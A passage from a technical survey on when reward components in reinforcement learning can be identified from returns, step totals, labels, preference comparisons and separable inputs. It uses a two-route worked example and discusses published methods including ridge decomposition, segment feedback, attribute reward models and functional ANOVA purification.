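where φ(s_t, a_t) is a list of features and W is the list of unknown weights. Let ζ be the features summed over a whole episode. Ignoring the discount for simplicity, as the proof does, the return is Wᵀζ plus noise. The weights are now the unknowns in an ordinary regression of returns on summed features. The proof fits them by ridge regression, which minimises

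½ Σ (return − Wᵀζ)² + ½ λ‖W‖²,

where the first sum runs over episodes and λ > 0 sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Zg.

Here each column of Z holds the summed features of one episode, g lists the returns, and I is the identity matrix. This formula yields a single W, so according to the proof, the data identify W and hence the step rewards.

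The penalty makes the answer unique. The matrix ZZᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, and adding λI raises each by λ, so ZZᵀ + λI is invertible for any data. Even with no episodes, ridge regression has a unique answer, W = 0. But the weights are not identifiable if some nonzero list V satisfies Vᵀζ = 0 for every possible episode, because W and W + V would then fit equally well. To exclude this, the summed features must have full rank, equal to the number of weights. Neither the proposition nor its proof includes that condition.

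The two-route example shows what can happen without it. Use one feature for each transition, which allows any step rewards, and restore the discount. The summed features, in the order A→B, A→C, B→T, C→T, are

(1, 0, 0.5, 0) through B and (0, 1, 0, 0.5) through C.

Their rank is 2, but there are four weights. With λ = 1, ridge regression estimates the reward on A→B as 0.44 after one episode through B, 0.74 after ten and 0.80 after a thousand. The estimates settle at 0.8 on A→B, 0.4 on B→T and zero on the C route. These give the correct returns of 1 and 0 and are the smallest-norm solution, as in the table of step totals. But the true reward on A→B is −1, so the estimate has the wrong sign, and more episodes stabilize it without correcting it. The estimates are a shaped version of the true rewards, with Φ(B) = 3.6 and Φ(C) = 4.

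Leaving out the discount doesn't help. The returns become 3 and 2, and ridge regression approaches an equal split of each return between its two steps. The problem also arises when transitions are random. Suppose each choice at A sometimes leads to the other state, and the reward depends only on state and action. Adding 1 to both rewards at A and subtracting 2 from the rewards at B and C still leaves every discounted return unchanged.

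With fewer features, the conclusion of Proposition 1 can be correct. Suppose we know that the total reward is w times the energy used plus v for reaching T, with energy use of 1 on A→B, 2 on A→C and none afterwards. The two returns give

w + 0.5v = 1 and 2w + 0.5v = 0,

so w = −1 and v = 4, which are the designer's values. The summed features now have full rank. Put in terms of potentials, no zero-initial shaping other than zero is a combination of these features. The proposition needs a condition like this one, and whether it holds depends on the features and the environment.

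Zhang, Du and colleagues tested GRD on eight robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with a single reward at the end of each episode and five runs per task. They compared it with IRCR, which spreads the return evenly over the steps, and with two versions of randomized return decomposition. GRD had the highest average return on all eight tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it reached about 15,000, against 12,500 for the best alternative. On Ant, which has four legs, the figures were about 6,500 and 6,000.

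Part of the advantage came from giving the agent only the parts of the state that GRD selected as relevant, since a version without this filter did worse on every task. The filter's strength, set by a penalty on the number of state variables that influence the reward, also mattered. On the Swimmer robot, the average return after a million steps was 159 with no penalty, 262 with a small penalty and 158 with one ten times larger.

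The researchers treat a higher return as a sign of better step rewards. A higher return is good evidence that the predicted rewards are useful for training, but weak evidence that they are the true rewards, because shaped rewards have the same optimal policies as the true ones. Plots for the Ant robot provide more direct evidence, since the predicted step rewards follow the true ones closely. The paper gives no numerical measure of that agreement and no such plots for the other seven robots.

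Time limits may explain why the match was good. The MuJoCo episodes had a limit of 1,000 steps, and the experiments used a discount of γ = 1, so shaping would change the return of an episode that reached the limit by Φ(s_n) − Φ(s_0). If episodes stop in many different states, the returns can stay the same only if Φ has the same value in all of those states as at the start. With γ = 1, a constant potential leaves every reward unchanged. The returns in these tasks could therefore be more informative than those in the two-route example, although Zhang, Du and colleagues did not test this.

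### Feedback on segments

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies how often an agent needs feedback. It divides each episode of H steps into m segments of equal length. At the end of each segment, the agent receives either the sum of the segment's rewards plus noise, or a thumbs up or down, with the probability of a thumbs up depending on the sum. The agent gets one signal per episode when m = 1 and one per step when m = H.

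They measure success by regret, the total amount by which the agent's expected returns fall short of the best possible over all the episodes it plays. For sums, the lowest achievable regret hardly depends on m. For thumbs up or down, it contains a factor of about exp(H r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest possible size of a step reward. If H r_max = 10, this factor is about 148 with one segment and 2.7 with five. The factor arises because a judge who sees a very good or very bad segment gives nearly the same answer every time, so small differences between actions rarely change the answer. Shorter segments have smaller sums, so the answers vary more.

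Liu and colleagues extended these results in October 2026 to problems with too many states for a table, assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. When the agent knows the transition probabilities, the regret after K episodes with sum feedback grows as d√(HK), apart from logarithmic factors. They proved a matching lower bound, and m appears in neither bound. Unknown transition probabilities add further terms but don't change this pattern. For thumbs-up-or-down feedback, they also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode. In their analysis, adapting the cuts to what happened in the episode had no substantial benefit, and equal segments gave the best bound.

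Finer feedback contains more information about the rewards but barely reduces regret. Suppose an agent always follows the same path of 100 different transitions, with no discount. One sum per episode leaves 99 step rewards free, five segment sums leave 95, and only 100 separate signals determine them all. Each segment sum fixes the potential where the segment ends but leaves the potentials of the states inside it free. Regret, however, depends only on the returns of whole policies, and shaping doesn't change how those compare. An agent that learns from episode returns can therefore have low regret even when its estimates of the step rewards are badly wrong. In the two-route example, the ridge estimates are wrong on all four transitions, but an agent that relied on them would still choose B and have no regret.

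All of these methods also let the agent see the states it visited and the actions it took. In a survey of related work, Liu and colleagues report that Zhuo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that see only an episode's total reward, not its trajectory. In the worst case, these agents' regret grows exponentially with episode length.

A score for a whole episode need not come from step rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) models ratings on a scale with several levels and lets the reward depend on the entire trajectory. Suppose a judge gives a robot 1 point for completing two chores and 0 for completing only one. Each chore would have to be worth 0 alone even though the two together are worth 1. Unless the state records which chores the robot has already done, no fixed reward for each chore fits these scores, and there are no true step rewards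 for a learning algorithm to find.

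## Which component labels are enough, and how many?

An observer who has totals or returns can also collect data about single components, for example by fitting a meter that records energy use on some steps. In the two-route example, two energy labels can determine every remaining value or leave one undetermined, depending on which transitions they cover.

### The rank test

Write the unknown component values as one list x, with kN entries for k components and N transitions. Every numerical observation is a weighted sum of these entries, so all the observations together form the system

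D x = y.

Each row of D holds the weights for one observation, and y lists the observed numbers. An energy label on A→B has weight 1 on the energy of A→B and 0 on the other seven values. The energy return through B has weight 1 on the energy of A→B and 0.5 on the energy of B→T.

D has one column for each of the kN unknowns. All the components are identifiable exactly when D has full column rank, meaning that its rank is kN.

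Sometimes the observer needs only one number, such as the energy on one step or the difference in energy between two routes. Any such quantity is a weighted sum c·x, and it is identifiable exactly when c is a linear combination of the rows of D. If c is λ_1 times the first row plus λ_2 times the second and so on, then the observer can compute c·x = λ_1 y_1 + λ_2 y_2 + …. Otherwise, there is a list of changes v with D v = 0 and c·v ≠ 0, so x and x + v fit the data equally well but give different values of c·x.

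The test is to add c to D as an extra row and check whether the rank rises. If it does, the data do not identify the quantity, and a label that measures it would provide new information. If the rank stays the same, an exact label would add nothing to what the observer could already work out.

The table applies the test to the two-route example, which has eight unknown values.

| Data | Equations | Rank | Free numbers |
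|---|---|---|---|
| Total returns | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Step totals | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Component returns | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Step totals and component returns | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| The same, plus energy labels on A→B and A→C | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| The same, plus energy labels on A→B and B→T | 10 | 7 | 1 |

Step totals and component returns have a joint rank of 6, not 8, because they overlap. The task and energy returns through B add up to the total return through B, which the step totals already determine, and the same holds for C.

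Energy labels on A→B and A→C supply the two missing equations. The label on A→B and the energy return through B are both −1, so the energy on B→T must be 0. The label on A→C and the energy return through C are both −2, so the energy on C→T is also 0. Subtracting energy from the step totals gives the four task values.

Labels on A→B and B→T are not enough. The first label and the energy return through B already determine the second label. Neither label gives any information about the route through C, where the energy could be −2 + b on A→C and −2b on C→T for any number b.

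Some questions need no labels. For example, B's energy advantage over C is the difference between two observed component returns. But we do need labels here to determine how much more energy the first step to C uses than the first step to B.

### Counting the labels

If the reward has k components, knowing their total on a transition leaves k − 1 values undetermined. Without further structure, labels on other transitions can't help determine them, so the observer needs (k − 1)N labels for N transitions.

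Component returns reduce this number because they link the transitions. If the observer knows every component return, component i is open only up to potential shaping, with a potential Φ_i that is zero at starting and terminal states. A label on component i for the transition from s to s′ rules out any change to that value, so

γΦ_i(s′) − Φ_i(s) = 0.

If the potential at one end of a labelled transition is zero, the potential at the other end must be zero too. So the potential at an intermediate state is zero if a chain of labelled transitions connects it to a starting or terminal state, regardless of the transitions' directions. When every intermediate state has such a chain, component i is uniquely determined. In the two-route example, labels on A→B and A→C connect both B and C to the start. Labels on A→B and B→T connect B to both the start and the terminal state but leave C unconnected.

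A loop of labels can do the same without reaching either end of an episode. If labels cover both the move from s to s′ and the move back, then Φ_i(s) = γΦ_i(s′) = γ²Φ_i(s), so Φ_i(s) must be zero when γ is below 1. A label can also span several steps. For example, an energy reading that covers the steps from state s to the end of the episode connects s directly to a terminal state.

Each label removes at most one free number, so with M intermediate states the observer needs at least M labels for each component, or (k − 1)M in all if the step totals are available too. A 10 by 10 grid with one start, one goal and two components needs 98 well-chosen labels, compared with more than 300 if the observer has only the step totals. If the observer instead labels 98 moves at random, and the start and goal are in opposite corners, about ten cells on average will have no label on any move into or out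 of them, and their potentials will stay free.

### Carrying labels over to other states

Even 98 labels may be too many, and in most realistic problems there are far more states than anyone could label. An assumption about the form of a component can extend a few labels to the rest. Suppose that each component is a weighted sum of d known features of the transition,

R_i(s, a, s′) = w_i1 φ_1(s, a, s′) + … + w_id φ_d(s, a, s′).

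The unknowns are now the d weights of each component, however many transitions there are. Labels on component i identify all its weights exactly when the features of the labelled transitions have rank d. With the step totals, labelling k − 1 components this way is enough, and takes at least (k − 1)d labels. Skalse and colleagues note that restricting rewards to be linear in features may reduce their ambiguity, but leave the details to future work.

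In the two-route example, suppose the energy component is w times the distance travelled, plus v for arriving at T. The distance is 1 on A→B, 2 on A→C and 0 on the last steps. Assume the observer has the step totals but no component returns. Labels on A→B and A→C have the features (1, 0) and (2, 0), which have rank 1. Both labels give w = −1 and leave v undetermined. Labels on A→B and B→T have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have rank 2. They give w = −1 and v = 0, which determine the energy on all four transitions.

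This reverses the earlier result, where the labels on A→B and A→C were the useful pair because the component returns linked the two steps of each route. Here, the features link similar steps, so the best labels are on steps that differ.

Even if only a few of the weights are identifiable, the observer can predict a component on an unlabelled transition whose features are a combination of the features of labelled transitions. For example, the label on A→B alone is enough to determine the energy on A→C, which is −2, but not the energy on C→T.

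All of this depends on the assumed form being correct. If overheating made the true energy reward on A→C −2.5, we would still infer −2 from the labels on A→B and B→T. Subtracting that −2 from the total would put the remaining −0.5 in the task component. A label on A→C would reveal the error, even though it is redundant under the rank test, so it is sensible to collect a few more labels than the minimum.

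### When the test barely passes

The rank test has a yes-or-no answer, but noisy labels make some identifiable values much harder to estimate than others. Suppose the labels have independent errors with standard deviation σ. The least-squares estimate of a quantity c·x then has variance

σ² cᵀ(DᵀD)⁻¹c.

If c is an eigenvector of DᵀD with length 1 and eigenvalue λ, the variance is σ²/λ. The number of repeated observations needed for a given precision is therefore proportional to 1/λ. If λ is zero, the rank test fails and no number of repetitions is enough.

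Suppose a robot's energy reward is w times distance plus v times the load it carries. Two labelled steps both cover a distance of 1, with loads of 1 and 1.1. The estimate of v is the difference between the labels divided by 0.1, so its standard error is √2σ/0.1, or about 14σ. With loads of 1 and 2, it would be about 1.4σ. Reaching that precision with loads of 1 and 1.1 would take 100 times as many repeated labels.

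Discounting has a similar effect on chains of labels. Suppose the component returns are exact but the labels are noisy. If a chain of n labels connects a state to a terminal state, the error in its potential is a sum of label errors, with later errors counting for less. If a chain of the same length connects it to the start instead, the observer has to divide a similar sum by γⁿ, which makes the standard error 1/γⁿ times as large. This factor is 1,024 for γ = 0.5 and ten steps, but only 2.7 for γ = 0.99 and 100 steps. Working backwards from the end of the episode is therefore better when discounting is strong.

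### Comparisons on one component

People often find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on either. A judge could watch two clips of a robot and say which one used less energy, ignoring everything else. In the noisy-judge model of Skalse and colleagues, applied here to component i alone, the probability of preferring clip ζ_2 to clip ζ_1 is

exp(βG_i(ζ_2)) / [exp(βG_i(ζ_1)) + exp(βG_i(ζ_2))],

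where G_i is the component return of a clip and β measures how reliably the judge picks the better one. With β known and unlimited answers, each pair of clips supplies one linear equation for the difference between their component returns.

How useful these equations are depends on which clips the judge sees. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues shows that comparisons between fragments of any length, starting anywhere, identify the reward on every possible transition. The proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. The log-odds of preferring the transition, divided by β, equal its reward. In the two-route example with β = 1, an energy judge would prefer A→B to the empty fragment about 27% of the time and A→C about 12% of the time, which gives log-odds of −1 and −2.

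Their Theorem 3.9 covers comparisons between complete trajectories from the start. These identify differences between returns but not their level, so the potential must still have the same value at all starting states, but that value no longer has to be zero. For labels, this means that a chain can no longer end at the start. In the two-route example, suppose the observer has the step totals and compares complete routes on energy. Labels on A→B and A→C now leave one number free, a constant that can be added to the energy on both B→T and C→T, and a third label on one of those steps is needed to fix it.

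Many preference datasets contain only fragments of equal length. Adding b to a component on every transition changes the return of every n-step fragment by b(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), which cancels in a comparison, so an unknown constant remains in every component. Equal lengths also rule out comparing a single transition with an empty fragment, as the proof of Theorem 3.8 does. If the judge can compare any two single transitions, the answers determine every difference between rewards, and only the constant remains unknown. Longer fragments may leave more undetermined. Skalse and colleagues list limits on fragment length among their open problems.

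The table shows how many numbers stay free when the observer has the step totals and one type of data for each component. The general counts assume that every reachable state can lead to a terminal state.

| Data on each component | Free numbers in general | In the two-route example |
|---|---|---|
| None | (k − 1)N | 4 |
| Comparisons of complete trajectories | (k − 1)(M + 1) | 3 |
| Returns | (k − 1)M | 2 |
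| Comparisons of single transitions | k − 1 | 1 |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length | 0 | 0 |

Comparisons of single transitions leave only a constant offset undetermined in each component. One numerical label for each component except one would remove these offsets. The offsets still matter for explanations if episodes vary in length.

These counts depend on the judge making errors, because a judge who never errs reveals only the order of the clips. The error rate reveals the size of the difference between two clips, but only if errors are frequent enough to measure. When two clips differ by 1 and β = 1, estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 answers. When they differ by 6, the judge picks the worse clip only once in about 400 comparisons, and the same precision takes about 40,000 answers.

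If β is unknown, each component also has an unknown scale, which the step totals can often determine. Suppose fragment comparisons show that energy rewards on the four transitions are in the proportions −1, −2, 0, 0 and task rewards are in the proportions 0, 0, 1, 1. The step totals of −1, −2, 4 and 4 then require a scale of 1 for energy and 4 for the task. If the two components had the same proportions, the totals could not determine each scale because they would depend only on the sum of the two.

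*PrefPalette* (2025), a method for modelling the preferences of different communities, uses comparisons of this type for text. For each attribute, a strong language model writes variations of a text that differ in that attribute, and a small model learns to score the attribute from the resulting pairs. A sigmoid function then converts the score into an intensity between 0 and 1. Adding the same constant to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but change the intensities. For example, scores of 0 and 1 become intensities of 0.50 and 0.73, while scores of 3 and 4 become 0.95 and 0.98.

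*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each of several teachers from that teacher's comparisons of trajectory segments. If each teacher judges a single component, the rank test applies to each model separately. Teachers can also judge by a weighted mixture of d components. Adikari and colleagues point out that answers under one fixed weighting then constrain one combination of the components and leave d − 1 directions free. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead studies comparisons made on all objectives at once.

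### Reading components from the code

If an engineer wrote the reward as a program, the program may already contain the components. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to extract them. One model identifies the meaningful parts of the reward function's Python code and rewrites the function to return each part separately. The system runs the new code, and a second model checks that it does what the user asked. If either step fails, a third model suggests a correction based on the code and the error message, and the first model tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

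The researchers tested the system on a simulated plant with four connected water tanks. Two pumps must keep the lower two tanks at chosen levels, but each pump affects more than one tank, so improving one part of the reward can worsen another. The system combines the separate rewards with simulated future trajectories to show which parts an action is expected to improve, and when.

Readable code is the best possible source of labels for the rank test because it provides a label for every component on every transition, including transitions that no agent has reached. The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as a component. Suppose the code penalises (e_1 + e_2)², where e_1 and e_2 are the errors in the two water levels. Expanding the square gives e_1² + e_2² + 2e_1e_2, and the last term belongs to neither tank alone. The language model has to assign it to the existing components or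 make it a separate one.

Checking that the new parts add up to the original reward is useful, but changes that cancel each other out would pass, so someone must also compare each part with the code. Kim and colleagues report that the system, using GPT-4.1, matched 96.7% of user questions to the right explanation tool, but this figure does not measure how accurately it splits rewards.

### Partly labelled reward models

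Developers of language models face the same choice of labels on a large scale. They train reward models to score responses to prompts, and some of these models also score attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. Each response counts as a single step, so shaping doesn't arise. However, the overall score is often a weighted sum of the attribute scores, and the weights may be unknown too. Attribute labels cost much more to collect than preferences between whole responses, so most datasets have far fewer of them.

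*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies which attribute labels to collect. Its model predicts ten attributes of a response and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. The model is trained on overall preferences and on labels for which of two responses is better on one attribute. GPT-4o judged the attributes on the UltraFeedback dataset, and the researchers computed the overall preferences as a linear combination of its judgements. Each round added 320 attribute labels.

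One selection rule chose the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty the most, which is known as maximizing expected information gain. This resembles the rank test, since a label the model can already predict has little value. Over five runs, the rule improved accuracy on the attributes faster than random selection. Choosing the labels with the highest predicted variance made no significant difference. Accuracy on the overall preferences was about the same under every rule, so models with similar overall accuracy differed in how well they had learned the attributes.

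The benefit also depended on the model's initial text features. Extra labels brought little or no improvement when Laguna and colleagues used features from Llama 3 8B, whose training data probably included the dataset. These features already had strong linear correlations with the attributes. Even with these features, comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine each attribute's score only up to a constant that can differ for each prompt, so they can't establish whether an answer to one question is safer than an answer to another.

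Another approach is to combine datasets that label different attributes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used 569,000 examples with 19 attributes. Each example has labels for only some attributes, and the training loss leaves out the rest. This is correct under the rank test, because a missing label provides no equation and filling in a zero would add a false one. The model generates a range of possible scores for each attribute instead of a single number. It averaged 66.2 over five benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, an earlier model with the same training data and underlying language model.

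Those benchmarks test the overall ranking of responses, so they would not reveal errors in the attributes that offset each other. Wang, He and colleagues also compared their model's predictions for two attributes directly with repeated human ratings. On helpfulness, the predicted distribution was closer to the human one (a distance of 0.80) than a fixed distribution used for every response (1.03). On correctness, the model did better on the same measure, 0.85 against 1.02, but slightly worse on two others. The other 17 attributes had no such check. Laguna and colleagues warn that uneven labelling across datasets, as in ArmoRM's training data, can introduce bias, since an attribute may be labelled only for certain kinds of text.

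Plentiful preference data can make scarce attribute labels more useful. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two linear predictors on shared features from a language model, one to learn an overall score from pairs of responses and the other to learn several attribute scores from numerical labels. The two datasets did not need to contain the same responses. With 40,000 preference pairs and 20,000 responses with attribute labels, joint training of Mistral 7B raised the attribute predictor's benchmark scores from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench. It also helped in the three other model and data combinations they tested.

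The preference pairs contain no direct information about individual attributes, so the gain must come from better features. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. One condition is that the covariance matrices of the features are positive definite, so they have full rank. The attribute labels can then identify the weights of every attribute for a given set of features. However, the guarantee and the benchmark results concern only the average.

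Component labels are sometimes far more plentiful than totals. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a model to judge the work of coding agents. A language model labelled about 150,000 pieces of work for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user. Only 4% also had a measure of success, which was how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. Training on both kinds of label let the model also learn from the other 96%. On SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, using the model to choose the best of eight attempts gave a success rate 15.9 percentage points higher than choosing at random, counting only tasks where the choice could affect the result.

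The designers did not intend these features as rewards to be added up; the features are warning signs. If success were a weighted sum of them plus a constant, there would still be 25 unknown numbers even with every feature labeled, and finding them would take at least 25 outcomes with linearly independent features. The training data had 4,266 outcomes, but the weights of features that nearly always occur together would still be poorly determined.

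## When do separate inputs pin the components down?

Knowing what each component depends on can replace most of the labels. Suppose a robot's energy penalty depends only on the force of its motors, and its task reward only on the position of the object it is moving. If the force changes while the object's position stays the same, the total changes by exactly as much as the energy penalty.

Write x_i for the part of the state and action that component i depends on. With separate inputs, the total reward is

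R = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_k(x_k),

where each f_i can be any function of its own input. Assume for now that the observer knows the step totals.

### Why only constants remain

Suppose that every combination of inputs occurs, and that another list of functions g_1, …, g_k gives the same totals. Let h_i = g_i − f_i. Then

h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + … + h_k(x_k) = 0

for every combination. Hold x_2, …, x_k fixed and change x_1. The other terms stay the same, so h_1 must stay the same too, which makes it a constant c_1. Repeating this for each input shows that every h_i is a constant c_i, and that c_1 + … + c_k = 0. Adding such constants never changes a total, so they make up the whole ambiguity.

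The step totals therefore leave k − 1 numbers free when the inputs are separate, however many values the inputs can take, and (k − 1)N when they are not. With separate inputs, each component can shift only by a constant, and the constants must sum to zero, so the totals determine every difference f_i(x_i) − f_i(x_i′) between two values of the same input.

The observer can also test the assumption that the components have separate inputs. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a sum of separate functions must satisfy R(0,0) + R(1,1) = R(0,1) + R(1,0), so totals that break this equation rule out separate inputs. Even when the totals satisfy it, the observer can't tell which function is the energy component without knowing which input energy depends on.

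### Combinations that never occur

With two binary inputs, the four unknown values are f_1(0), f_1(1), f_2(0) and f_2(1). The table shows how many remain free for different sets of observed combinations.

| Combinations that occur | Rank | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | 1 |
| Any three | 3 | 1 |
| Only (0,0) and (1,1) | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, the two equations have no unknown in common. The observer can add one number to f_1(0) and subtract it from f_2(0), and add a different number to f_1(1) and subtract it from f_2(1), so even the difference f_1(1) − f_1(0) is no longer identifiable. This would happen if a robot used high force exactly when its object was in one particular place.

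For two components, the number of free values can be found from a graph with a dot for each value of x_1 and each value of x_2, and a line between any two values that occur together. Within a connected piece of the graph, changing a component's value at one dot forces a change at all the others, so the number of free values equals the number of separate pieces. If each input has ten values, 19 well-chosen combinations out of 100 are enough to connect all the dots, but they leave no spare equation for testing the assumption. With three or more components, the rank test gives the number of free values.

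In the two-route example, suppose that energy depends only on the distance travelled and the task reward only on whether the step reaches T. The distance is 1 on A→B, 2 on A→C and 0 on the last steps. One piece of the drawing then joins distances 1 and 2 to "not at T", and the other joins distance 0 to "at T". Two numbers are free instead of four, so the observer can't tell how the reward of 4 on the last steps divides between task and energy. But distances 1 and 2 are in the same piece, so in every solution the energy reward is 1 higher on A→B than on A→C, and B's whole advantage comes from energy, as in the designer's components. If another step covered a distance of 1 and reached T, it would connect the two pieces and leave only a constant offset.

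Inputs that merely tend to move together don't enlarge the ambiguity, but they make the components harder to estimate. If R = ax_1 + bx_2 plus noise and the inputs have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate of a is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²). For the same precision as with uncorrelated inputs, the observer needs about 5 times as many observations at ρ = 0.9 and about 50 times as many at ρ = 0.99.

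### Inputs that components share

Often two components depend on the same thing. The slope of the ground might affect both a robot's energy use and its task reward, so that

R = f_1(x_1, z) + f_2(x_2, z),

where z is the slope. For any function c(z), adding c(z) to f_1 and subtracting it from f_2 leaves the totals unchanged. If all combinations of x_1 and x_2 occur at every slope, no other change is possible, because the earlier proof applies with z held fixed. The constant it leaves can differ from one slope to the next.

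If k components share an input with m values, the totals leave (k − 1)m numbers undetermined. When the shared input is slope, for example, the totals determine how much more energy high force uses than low force on the same slope, but not how much more low force uses uphill than on the flat.

The theorem of Wang and colleagues on sums of agent values, mentioned in connection with step totals, gives a formula for a case of this kind. In its simplest version, all n agents observe the state s, and the target y is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The least-squares solution is

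Q_i(s, a_i) = E[y | s, a_i] − ((n − 1)/n) E[y | s] + w_i(s).

The first term is the average target when agent i takes action a_i and the others act as they did in the data. The second term subtracts most of the state's overall average. The terms w_i(s) can be any numbers that sum to zero across agents in each state.

If the target in that state is a sum f_1(a_1) + … + f_n(a_n), the first two terms equal f_i(a_i) minus its average, plus 1/n of the average total. The formula therefore recovers the differences in f_i between an agent's actions, but its equal division of the average total among agents is only a convention.

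The leftover constants can vary with the state because the state is a shared input. In the general version, each agent has its own observation, but every observation reveals the underlying state. The proof solves a separate least-squares problem for each state, and nothing connects the constants in one state to those in another.

The formula also requires the agents to choose their actions independently. Suppose agent 1's first action adds 1 to the reward, its second adds nothing, and agent 2 has no effect. Each agent uses its two actions equally often, but both agents take the same-numbered action 90% of the time. The average reward is then 0.9 when agent 2 takes its first action and 0.1 when it takes its second, so the formula would wrongly attribute a difference of 0.8 to agent 2's actions. The least-squares solution would still be correct, because all four combinations occur. Wang and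 colleagues show that when the choices aren't independent, or the observations don't reveal the state, finding the solution is as hard as a general class of least-squares problems, so they think a simple formula is unlikely.

Their experiments test whether learning is stable, not whether it recovers each agent's contribution. In a problem with two agents, two states and two actions each, repeated fitting to uniformly random data made the Q-values grow without limit for γ between 0.8 and 1. Learning was stable when the data came from the agents' current policy with a little random exploration, such as 1% or 10%. On nine maps of the video game StarCraft II, the researchers trained three methods on stored data. VDN, which sums the agents' values, did poorly, while QTRAN and QPLEX, which are not limited to sums, did much better. To meet the theorem's assumptions, the researchers appended the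 full state to every agent's observation, which made the state a shared input.

### What centring settles

As in the additive models mentioned earlier, centring over a stated distribution puts the overall average in a separate constant μ:

R = μ + f_1(x_1) + … + f_k(x_k).

Two solutions can differ only by a constant c_i in each component. If every component averages zero in both solutions, each c_i must be zero, so the solution is unique.

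But suppose the energy reward is −1 at low force and −2 at high force, and both forces are equally common. The centred values are 0.5 and −0.5, so using low force appears to earn energy. The average energy reward, −1.5, is included in μ along with the average task reward, and no amount of data can show how much of μ came from each.

The centred values also depend on the distribution. If the robot used low force 90% of the time, they would be 0.1 and −0.9. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) also notes this dependence and uses the distribution of the observed inputs. Collecting more data can then shift every component even if the reward function stays the same. Anyone comparing components from two datasets should therefore centre both over the same distribution, or compare only differences, such as the gap of 1 between low and high force.

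Knowing where a component is truly zero is better than centring it. For example, if motors use no energy when switched off, and the data include steps with the motors off, those steps act as labels for the energy component, and setting its reward to zero there recovers its actual level.

### Interactions between inputs

A reward may also depend on two inputs jointly. Statisticians then add an interaction term:

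R = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_12(x_1, x_2).

The functions f_1 and f_2 are called main effects, and this way of writing a function is called the functional ANOVA decomposition. Without further conditions, a function has many such decompositions. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) notes that a main effect can be moved into an interaction without changing any prediction.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show how misleading this can be. Take two binary inputs and a reward of 1 when both are 1, which is the logical operation AND. An OR reward, which is 1 when at least one input is 1, looks like a different kind of interaction. The researchers' solution, called purification, moves as much as possible out of the interaction:

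1. Subtract the average of each row of the interaction table and add it to the main effect of that row's input.
2. Do the same for the columns, and repeat both steps until every row and column averages zero.
3. Move the average of each main effect into f_0.

If the four combinations are equally common, AND splits into a constant of 0.25, main effects of −0.25 and 0.25 for the values 0 and 1 of each input, and an interaction of 0.25 when the inputs match and −0.25 when they differ. OR has a constant of 0.75, the same main effects, and the same interaction with its signs reversed. Each purified interaction is a multiple of XOR, which depends only on whether the inputs differ.

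The purified interaction is also the error that remains when a sum of separate components is fitted to a reward. In the second state of Wang and colleagues' two-state problem, the reward is an AND: it is 1 if both agents take their first action and 0 otherwise. With uniform data, the best sum fitted to that reward alone predicts 0.75 when both agents take their first action, 0.25 when only one does and −0.25 when neither does, so every prediction is off by 0.25.

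Purification also gives a rule for terms that belong to no single component, such as the 2e_1e_2 in the squared water-tank error from the previous section. Suppose the errors e_1 and e_2 vary independently and each averages 0.5. Then

2e_1e_2 = 2(e_1 − 0.5)(e_2 − 0.5) + e_1 + e_2 − 0.5,

so e_1 goes to the first tank and e_2 to the second. If the errors averaged zero, nothing would move. The split thus depends on how the plant was running when the data were collected, as well as on the reward code.

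Correlated inputs require a stronger condition than centring. For inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, Lengerich and colleagues consider interactions of the form (x_1 − α)(x_2 − β). These average zero whenever αβ = −ρ. Many pairs of α and β satisfy this, and each pair gives different main effects. The functional ANOVA removes this freedom by requiring the interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of either input alone. To meet this requirement, *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022) fits a sum of two functions, one of each input, to the interaction. It then subtracts the sum from the interaction and adds each function to the corresponding main effect.

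Main effects then depend on the correlation. In an example with several correlation patterns, *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) finds that the component functions change while their sum stays the same. Some components gain curved terms that the original function did not contain. For example, if x_1 and x_2 are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the main effects of their product x_1x_2 are ρ/(1 + ρ²) times (x_i² − 1). They are zero at ρ = 0 and 0.4(x_i² − 1) at ρ = 0.5. If a reward has no interaction, correlation can change only its constants.

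*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) proves that a unique decomposition exists for dependent inputs under two conditions on their distribution. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) cites later results under other assumptions. No unique decomposition exists when the inputs determine each other, as when only (0,0) and (1,1) occur, so any such assumptions must exclude this case.

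### The Factorized Scheduling Principle

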